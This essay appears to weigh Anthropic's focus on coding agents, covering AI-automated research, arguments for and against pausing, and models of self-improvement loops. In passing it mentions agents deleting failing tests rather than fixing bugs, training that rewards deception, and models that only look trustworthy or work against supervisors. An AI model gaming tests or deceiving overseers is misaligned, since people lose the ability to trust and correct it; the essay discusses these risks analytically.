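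In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra discusses an idea from Narayanan's work. She says that developers have to test self-driving cars and travel-booking agents in real conditions so that the systems can learn from their failures. Developers then have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Neither researcher claims that code is safer, but a defender of the bet can add that a coding agent can fail a thousand times on a copy of some software without harming the software's users. If an agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, an engineer can notice before approving the change. The company can then correct the habit before it lets agents manage bank accounts.

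Cotra and Narayanan, however, were discussing speed. The need for real-world testing slows AI development, and code avoids much of that delay. Critics can therefore use the same fact against Anthropic, because agents also improve quickly in a field where their failures have minor consequences.

The bet is also in some tension with what Anthropic wrote in 2023. Anthropic distinguished outcome-oriented learning, in which a system tries strategies until one succeeds, from process-oriented learning, in which experts coach it on the individual steps. It thought process-oriented learning might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems, because people would continue to understand the steps and training would not reward a system for reaching its goal by deception or by acquiring resources. Reinforcement learning that scores a program only by whether it passes its tests is outcome-oriented.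 A defender could reply that people or other models can use a log to score the steps as well, and that Anthropic had said it wanted to study mixtures of the two. Still, because results are easy to check, it is tempting to train on them alone.

The argument from checking holds only if people and their tools catch harmful actions more reliably in code than in other work, and keep catching them when agents write more code than anyone can read. Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck. What developers learn from coding agents would also have to apply in harder fields, where agents handle money or laboratory equipment.

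### Agents that do safety research

Anthropic's *Core views* already assumed in 2023 that people would need help from AI systems to supervise advanced AI. These systems would either partly supervise themselves or assist human supervisors. Coding agents extend that help from supervision to research, since safety experiments need much the same engineering as other AI research.

Anthropic reported its best example in April 2026. Its researchers had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. They measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined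 running time and about $18,000 of computing power. If the weak model had scored 60 and the strong model trained on correct answers had scored 80, the people would have reached about 65 and the agents about 79.

The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The problem suited agents unusually well because it came with a number to improve. Much of safety research is harder to score. One example is deciding whether a model that passes every test is trustworthy or has only learned to look trustworthy.

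Even if agents are good at safety research, they also speed up capabilities research, so it matters which they speed up more. Suppose that a dangerous capability is four years away at the present pace and that safety researchers need six years to prepare for it. If agents double the speed of both, the capability arrives in two years and the preparation takes three. Safety is then one year late instead of two, but legislators, who work no faster than before, have two fewer years to act. To be ready in time, safety research would have to speed up at least one and a half times as much as capabilities research. Anthropic's stated aim in 2023 was to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which is the right aim, but a coding agent doesn't automatically achieve it. If anything, clear scores seem more common in capabilities research, so agents would speed it up more.

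Carlsmith supports using AI for this purpose but is frightened by how much may depend on it. The best plan he knows for aligning superintelligent AI is to get lucky or to get AI systems to solve the problem. People would have little experience with these systems and would find their results increasingly hard to judge, and some of the systems might be working against them. The systems would also have to make huge progress quickly, in a field where researchers can't learn from the most serious failures by trial and error. He thinks this might be enough, but that nobody should bet every human life on it.

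The defence would be much stronger if, before the dangers arrived, agents produced safety findings that held up on frontier models, including on questions without a ready-made score. Anthropic would also have to give the agents enough computing power when its product teams wanted the same chips. In September, Amodei called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up, which suggests he doesn't think faster safety research is enough by itself.

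### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith is a useful defender because he states the opposing case fully. He worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019, largely on the risks of advanced AI, before joining Anthropic to help decide what character and values Claude should have. Like Karnofsky, he is an employee and not a neutral judge, and he acknowledges that a salary and shares could distort his views.

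He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, although he is less sure of this than he would like. He lists things a frontier company can do more easily than outsiders: research safety on the newest models, demonstrate alarming behaviour, improve industry norms, support regulation or a pause, and shift heavily to automated safety research at the right moment. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs what the company adds to the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing elsewhere, since Anthropic has absorbed so many of the people who work on safety.

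On the other side, he believes there is at least a 10% chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his opinion, the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk, so the only acceptable reason to try to build it is that somebody else otherwise would. One reader commented that the essay reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

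His judgement is about the whole company and doesn't address coding agents. Someone could agree with it and still wish Anthropic had found a product less useful for building AI. Defenders of the bet would have to show that no such product could have kept the company at the frontier, or that the agents' contribution to safety makes up for their greater usefulness in building AI.

### The argument against pausing alone

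If nobody else would build superintelligence, Carlsmith's justification would not hold. Critics therefore ask why Anthropic doesn't stop. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic answers that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a joint pause. A solo pause would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, check on one another, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Checking is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic points out that countries have built verification systems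 for other technologies, including missiles, but that doing so took decades.

A subtler argument for stopping alone starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Some philosophers think a person in that position should follow the policy they want everyone to follow, especially when the others reason in the same way. Carlsmith rejects this argument for AI because some current and potential competitors appear determined to continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would be no evidence of theirs. Karnofsky likewise told Wiblin that he rejects the idea that everyone in the industry wants to slow down but feels forced to race.

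The case against pausing alone thus depends on some rival being about as capable, less careful and unwilling to stop. It is weaker if much of the pressure on that rival comes from Anthropic, since a pause by Anthropic would then slow the others down too. In September 2026 the rivals publicly supported slowing down, which also makes it a little less certain that they would all carry on if Anthropic paused. Amodei did not test this by slowing down first. Infobae observed that the only step he committed Anthropic to taking without waiting for others was letting outsiders inspect the company.

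Anthropic also has less extreme alternatives than stopping completely. It could keep training models but delay the release of its coding agents, as it did with the first Claude, or reserve the strongest ones for safety research. Even if a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, it doesn't follow that these smaller steps would too, although each would reduce the company's income and might cause it to fall behind the frontier.

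Carlsmith himself thinks Anthropic should perhaps leave the race at some point, whatever its rivals do, and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that the company would do so, given the commercial momentum against leaving.

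## The case that the bet changes little

Sceptics give two independent reasons to doubt that Anthropic's bet on coding agents matters a great deal, an assumption its critics and defenders share. Some think that agents writing code for human engineers are just good tools, so the feedback loop that critics fear is weak. Others accept that the loop may be powerful but think it would have arrived without Anthropic.

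### Faster coding under human control

Much of the scepticism about the loop came in response to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the article "to some degree" a "bait and switch". He wrote that it warned of people losing control of self-improving AI but showed only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He accepted that recursive self-improvement had been achieved if the term just meant people using AI as a coding tool. But he thought a machine that could do anything a person can, without supervision, would require new ideas, not just better-optimised code.

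The charge is partly fair. Anthropic did write that AI systems were not yet building their own successors, so it didn't hide the difference between that and writing code. But its most striking figures were about code, even though its gravest warning was about AI improving itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* pointed out that Anthropic's article never separated the gains due to AI improving AI from those due to more computing power, more data and human-led research.

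Marcus is less dismissive than his title suggests. He calls the progress real and says Anthropic's argument for slowing AI research deserves consideration. He credits much of the progress to the tools around the model rather than to larger models. If he is right about the tools, products like Claude Code are an important source of progress, and a bet on them matters more than he implies.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, took a similar view in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He thought the growing share of code written by AI showed that the technology was helpful, but not that it was "a great leap", and he left open whether progress would speed up. He also doubted that Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown was genuine. The company had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing only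 days earlier. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. Anthropic's interest in sounding powerful is a good reason to check its figures, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### Naam's estimate of the loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to do so autonomously at some point. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he estimated that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

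Suppose engineers make AI software 10% better, and the improved AI then finds a further improvement on its own. If each further improvement is also 10%, the loop sustains itself, and if each is larger than the last, progress accelerates. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, the AI would find only another 1% or 2%, then a fraction of a percent, and the total gain would level off between 11% and 13%.

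Naam's figure comes from a model of the loop, not a direct measurement. He draws on three kinds of evidence, which he summarises in a follow-up essay.

Naam begins with how long AI systems can work on research without help. OpenAI reported that, without human intervention, its models completed 86% of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. Extrapolating from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Naam would have expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to reach about four hours, 16 times his estimate for OpenAI's internal research tasks.

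He acknowledges that the tasks differ, so some gap is to be expected. A more serious problem is that the 15-minute figure measures independence, not usefulness. An agent that does three hours of work and needs one correction fails by this measure, yet it may save a researcher most of an afternoon. Anthropic's own data show the same difference. By Naam's reading, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

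The second kind of evidence concerns how much useful work the extra AI activity produces. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's use of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) grew 124-fold per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. This is probably Naam's strongest comparison, although the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research. Experiments need chips as well as code, and agents might help researchers choose better experiments without running many more.

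His third kind of evidence is that each further improvement in AI takes more resources than the last. Training a model for longer, or letting it think for longer before it answers, brings smaller and smaller gains. Naam adds that, according to Anthropic, more powerful AI has been key to keeping up the current pace of progress. He takes this as a sign of how much is now needed just to sustain that pace. But Anthropic's statement also implies that progress would have slowed without the AI systems' help, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this help changes little.

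Naam calls the resulting range a "tentative calibration" and wants better data. Other work also suggests that an explosion is hard to get. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord studied growth so fast that capabilities would in theory become infinite at a definite date. He found that this can happen only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, so a training run that always takes months would prevent it. Ord also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so ruling out the most extreme case doesn't rule out very rapid progress.

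The main limitation of Naam's argument here is that the critics' worry about pace doesn't depend on an explosion. Naam himself expects AI to progress incredibly quickly compared with nearly any other technology.

### Many small improvements or a few new ideas

Those on Anthropic's side answer that AI advances mostly through incremental work, which agents can increasingly do. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* in early 2026 that this work includes finding optimisations in complicated software and designing and testing training experiments. He thinks much of it reduces to software engineering. If he is right, Marcus's "code optimizations" are a large part of how AI gets better.

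The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, goes further. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics AI systems have recently excelled at, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people and don't stop at night, so he calculates that an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much each week as a human one.

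Naam's follow-up essay is partly an answer to this kind of calculation. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume that extra AI researchers keep adding a great deal. Naam cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and another by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the best available experiments with large teams of agents show logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100.

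However, he is describing how well teams of agents solve harder problems. He agrees that more agents can solve many problems faster, which is what a company would want if progress consists of thousands of small improvements. The disagreement is about what kind of problem holds AI research back. Naam and Marcus think the largest advances will require new concepts, while Patel thinks many easy improvements remain.

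Small improvements and new ideas probably both matter to research, and agents will probably speed up the small improvements first. That alone would make research faster for a while, even if the gains later ran out for lack of new ideas.

Marcus, Giansiracusa and Naam made these arguments before METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Iron Makes Iron*, which Ball wrote for Hyperdimensional a week after the report, mentions doubts from two others, David Holtz of OpenAI and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. The sceptics complained that the public evidence lacked rigour, partly because Anthropic had redacted so much, or that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

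METR's finding counts against Naam's earlier argument that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. It counts less against his estimate of the loop, because research can go twice as fast with AI help and still depend on people and ever more chips to keep going. But his estimate relies on measurements from before the report, and he has said it should change as new data arrive.

### Coding agents were coming anyway

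The argument from inevitability works even if the loop is strong. Code is abundant, easy to score and profitable, so every company that trained language models had good reason to teach them to program. If Anthropic had chosen another product, another company would have sold coding agents.

A habit among AI researchers supports this case. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, they "go all in on" a test once they see that current techniques can raise the score. In the early 2020s, for example, language models did very poorly on a benchmark of difficult mathematics questions. Larger models then made accurate answers practical, and AI companies added similar techniques to their training data. Programming is an equally inviting target and a much more profitable one.

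Ball claimed more broadly that automated AI research is a public goal of every frontier company. He thought the debate should be about how it happens, not whether it does. Other companies' statements in 2026 fit this. Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Tom's Hardware. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI described its Codex agent as a very early version of an AI researcher, and the Chinese company MiniMax advertised a model as "self-evolving". But these statements all came after Claude Code's release, so they are weak evidence of what rivals would have done without Anthropic's example.

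Noah Smith, the economics writer behind Noahpinion, gave the most sweeping version of the argument after METR's report. He thinks an intelligence explosion will happen if it is possible. He quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the advantages of automation are so great that anyone who bans it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. Smith is slightly more hopeful than Vinge about slowing AI down, but he doesn't believe anyone could stop it. He reasons that halving the pace of progress might move an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, a delay he calls "small potatoes" for anyone who expects a catastrophe.

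Ball writes about policy, Interconnects about how fast AI is improving, and Smith about slowing the whole industry. None of them discusses whether Anthropic should have built its business on code. A sceptic who concludes that Anthropic's bet changed little also has to argue that rivals would have produced equally good agents at about the same time. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the claim that somebody would have built them eventually.

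### Timing and the number of competitors

Critics answer that even a delay of a year or two could be valuable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's report, Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. He has seen no plan likely to make that go well and concludes that "We need more time." Anyone who agrees with him will care a lot whether Anthropic brought capable coding agents forward by two months or two years.

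Smith replies that a little more time wouldn't help, because alignment research can't keep up with an explosion. But he allows that slowing down might help if AI progress stays steady. This makes the two sceptical arguments hard to combine. If Naam is right that no explosion is near, Smith largely loses his reason for dismissing a few extra years. Smith's argument does apply if an explosion is possible, but then Naam's reassurance fails.

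The number of serious competitors also matters. Raemon argued that each additional one can make the others more ambitious, and it can also make a joint slowdown harder to arrange. Sceptics can answer that if Anthropic had chosen a different product, its engineers and customers might have gone to OpenAI or Google, leaving fewer but stronger competitors. That would be an improvement only if those companies were no more reckless than Anthropic.

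The AI researcher Jeremy Howard offered a different reply to the inevitability argument in June 2026, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should stop using that model for its own frontier research, while letting everyone else use it. In his view, the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. Anthropic, he said, had chosen the opposite of what its own warnings implied. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown and would prefer to make self-improving AI as widely available as possible.

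Howard is right that the leading company has a choice. But if it stopped, the frontier might still advance, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rival would then be the leader, and the rule would work only if the rival also agreed to stop.

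## Does faster coding make faster AI research?

Besides writing code, an AI research team has to choose experiments, wait for chips and work out what the results mean. An agent that makes programming ten times faster therefore speeds up the team's projects by less than ten times. How much less depends on how much time those other tasks take and whether agents can help with them too.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

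Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks and half of that is coding. An agent that codes ten times as fast as a person cuts the coding from five weeks to half a week, so the project takes five and a half weeks and is about 1.8 times as fast. If coding filled nine of the ten weeks, the project would take 1.9 weeks and be about 5.3 times as fast. In the first case, a still faster agent would add little, because even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Using the agent for some of the other work as well would help much more.

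Anthropic cited the law in June 2026, when its staff could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The company also reported that employees working with Claude were producing far more new ideas and tools than it could pursue.

The law assumes a fixed list of jobs, but agents lengthen it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so the fixes were useful but didn't save four years of anyone's time. Adding up the hours people would have needed to do the agents' work therefore overstates how much sooner the important projects finish.

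The number of chips also limits progress. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If agents multiply labour by 5.3 and the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes about 2.3 times as fast. With the smaller labour gain of 1.8 times, it becomes about 1.3 times as fast.

Nobody knows exactly how much labour and computing power each contribute to AI research. One attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power was inconclusive, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. If that split is typical, a team that uses agents to prepare more experiments will also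 need more chips to run them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports a survey that asked the company's research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Under the equal-powers assumption, those sacrifices would slow progress by 16% and 23%, so the answers imply that agents make research about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. People are not very good at answering such hypothetical questions, but this speedup is far smaller than the increases in code that AI companies report.

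### How much more code

Before the first release of Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, and by September it wrote over 90% of code contributions. Anthropic calculated that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter the figure was more than 45 times, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on the amended prospectus.

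Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. For the later figure, Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or explain how much of Claude's code reaches customers without people reworking it, and that no outside party has verified several of the company's operating metrics.

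The jump from eight to 45 is itself a reason for doubt. If the two figures measure the same thing, each engineer's output grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so progress can't have sped up in proportion to the amount of code.

Anthropic's spending is somewhat better evidence that the agents are useful. Valued at the prices customers pay, the company's internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it exceeded monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, for the first time. This use presumably costs Anthropic less than customers would pay, but the company could have sold much of that computing power or trained models with it, so its managers evidently think the agents are worth a great deal.

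In ordinary software development, a large increase in code can produce a smaller increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers to isolate the tools' effect. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

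Output rose much less at later stages of software development. Quartz reports that developers using conversational assistants wrote 741% more lines of code, submitted 65% more code for review and released 20% more software. They wrote about 8.4 times as much code as before, slightly more than the increase Anthropic reported in June. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

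They attribute the loss to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. The equal-powers formula has an elasticity of 1, and at an elasticity near 0 each input is almost useless without the other. If AI and human effort were equally important and a company increased AI effort tenfold without changing human effort, output would rise about 3.2-fold with an elasticity of 1, but by only 26% with an elasticity of 0.25.

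These results probably understate the gain for AI research. A company may delay a release because its customers don't want constant changes, and faster coding won't make people download an app they don't need. A researcher's script is useful once it has run the experiment, even if nobody uses it again. But people still control some steps in research, and a result has to pass through all of them before it improves a model.

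### Which research tasks agents can do

Results on particular tasks are a better guide than amounts of code to how many of those steps agents can take over. Anthropic's most impressive result comes from a test that it repeats for every model it releases. Claude has to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible, and the program must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

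Speed-ups like this can also relieve the shortage of chips, since faster training code lets a team run more experiments on the same hardware. But Anthropic warns that the result is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was. Experts have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the software that trains frontier models.

Claude has also improved at tasks with vaguer instructions. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one case, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with two to three days for a person. The fix was easy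 to check because the jobs stopped crashing, even though the problem was hard to diagnose.

Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly, using 129 moments in Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. For example, a researcher might be trying to find out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to the wrong turn and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

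The comparison favours the models, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it includes only moments when the person could have done better. The company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Across both sets, the models won roughly 42% of the time, but nobody knows how common each kind of moment is in ordinary research. Researchers also can't tell in advance which kind they are facing, so they would still need good judgement about when to take Claude's advice. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either figure.

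In September 2026, Anthropic combined its research tasks into a broader index. It found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. As of August, over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time.

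Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings, according to its September post. Claude also judged the success of the coding sessions and the research decisions, so three of these measures depend on Claude assessing Claude. Using the same kind of judge every time makes a trend easier to compare, but the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is assessing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* called the June figures "self-reported and unaudited". A share such as 26% can also rise without agents replacing any human research, because they take on work that nobody would otherwise have done.

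### OpenAI's uneven results

For comparison, OpenAI's own data separate tasks by length and kind. In March 2026, its agents, working without human help, completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). This could bias the figures either way. Researchers who learn what agents do well will give them more suitable tasks, which raises the success rate, while those who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks, which lowers it.

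Success also varies greatly by type of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, and the others are specific tasks.

| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
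| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Some of the lowest scores are for programming, so people still have to do some of the coding as well as supply the judgement. Software that serves a model to millions of users is large and complicated, and an agent can't easily try out changes on it without risk. The share of engineering work that agents can speed up is therefore well below 100%.

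OpenAI's researchers also described where the main ideas behind recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the central ideas and the models with helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

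These recollections come from a few people, but they suggest that an agent can contribute to an idea before it can be trusted to choose a research direction, and that agents are becoming capable of more. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Whether more research activity leads to better models is harder to observe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. Codex use had grown by then, but so had the supply of chips, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. The agents were still rarely used for high-level planning.

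### A test on unpublished research

Most tests of automated research give the agent a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent without one. The team recruited the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further credits for running experiments. Because the original papers weren't public, the agent couldn't look up the answers. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original researchers then graded it as if they were reviewing it for one.

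The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other scored 1. The authors thought the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents failed even though they proposed research directions close to those the human researchers had taken. The reviewers found these directions impressive, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team. But the agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and rejected them based on the results. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within about ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although they had days left and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

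The agents also sent their drafts to other AI systems for review. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, whereas a good doctoral student would probably have run a better experiment. Faster coding can't fix this failure of judgement, because the agents already had plenty of time to write more code.

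The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But anonymous conference reviewing is inconsistent too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the scores were low and both reviewers were highly confident.

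The software around the model might also have caused the failures. To check, the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex and saw nearly all of them again. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date.

The experiment tested whether an agent could do research alone, which is more demanding than speeding up a researcher's work. The agent was left alone for six days, but in practice a researcher could have told it on the first afternoon to use a better dataset. With that guidance, the same engineering might have saved weeks. The study is good evidence against full automation by mid-2026 models, but is compatible with a large gain for people who direct the agents closely.

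Directing agents closely also takes time, especially to check their work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which scientists used agents to update or rewrite research programs. In one, a set of quality checks that had taken more than 15 hours took less than 15 minutes. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and much of the scientists' effort moved from writing code to verifying it. One team could compare its rewritten program's output with the original's, and the two agreed in more than 99.8% of cases, but new AI research has no original to compare with.

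### When the gains feed on themselves

Amdahl's law describes a single round of improvement. If agents help to build better agents, the next round starts from a higher level, and the effect could grow. Cunningham of METR and his colleagues modelled this using algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. By one measure, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

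Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. Earlier discoveries may make later ones easier or, more often, harder, because researchers find the easy ones first. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can then help with the search. The model expresses each effect as an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Let

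- a be the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of discovery,
- b the effect of better algorithms on AI capability,
- c the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery.

Progress then accelerates by itself if a + b × c is greater than 1.

The threshold is 1 because growth is a percentage. If algorithms become twice as efficient and improvements arrive twice as fast, the yearly percentage gain stays the same. If improvements arrive more than twice as fast, the yearly gain rises even without more people or chips. In an invented example with a = 0.4, b = 2 and c = 0.2, the total is 0.8 and the acceleration dies out. Raising c to 0.35, perhaps through agents that are better at planning experiments, raises the total to 1.1, above the threshold.

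Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how close AI companies are to the threshold. On their figures, algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise Epoch AI's capabilities index by one point. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 15% more effective research eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. A one-point gain on the index therefore has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They estimate that a one-point gain actually makes it about 9% more productive, based on the productivity gains engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. They think this effect has been rising.

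On the economists' figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but coding agents could still more than double the effect of human research. If engineers improve AI software by 10%, the better AI finds a further 6%, then 3.6% and so on, for a total of about 25%, compared with 11% to 13% on Naam's estimate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another theoretical paper from September 2026, concludes that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

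But the estimate depends on uncertain inputs. The 9% relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which they may exaggerate. The 15% assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but one of the estimates the economists list is tenfold. With everything else unchanged, the tenfold rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than the economists assumed, each unit of it produces less and the threshold should be higher. The model is more useful for showing which numbers companies should publish than for determining which side of the threshold they are on.

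It also explains how coding agents could cause a burst of progress that later fades. Agents are likely to improve the parts of training where results are easy to check, such as the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code now uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no agent can more than double its efficiency. Further progress would depend on parts that are harder to test, such as the model's basic design. AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at most other work.

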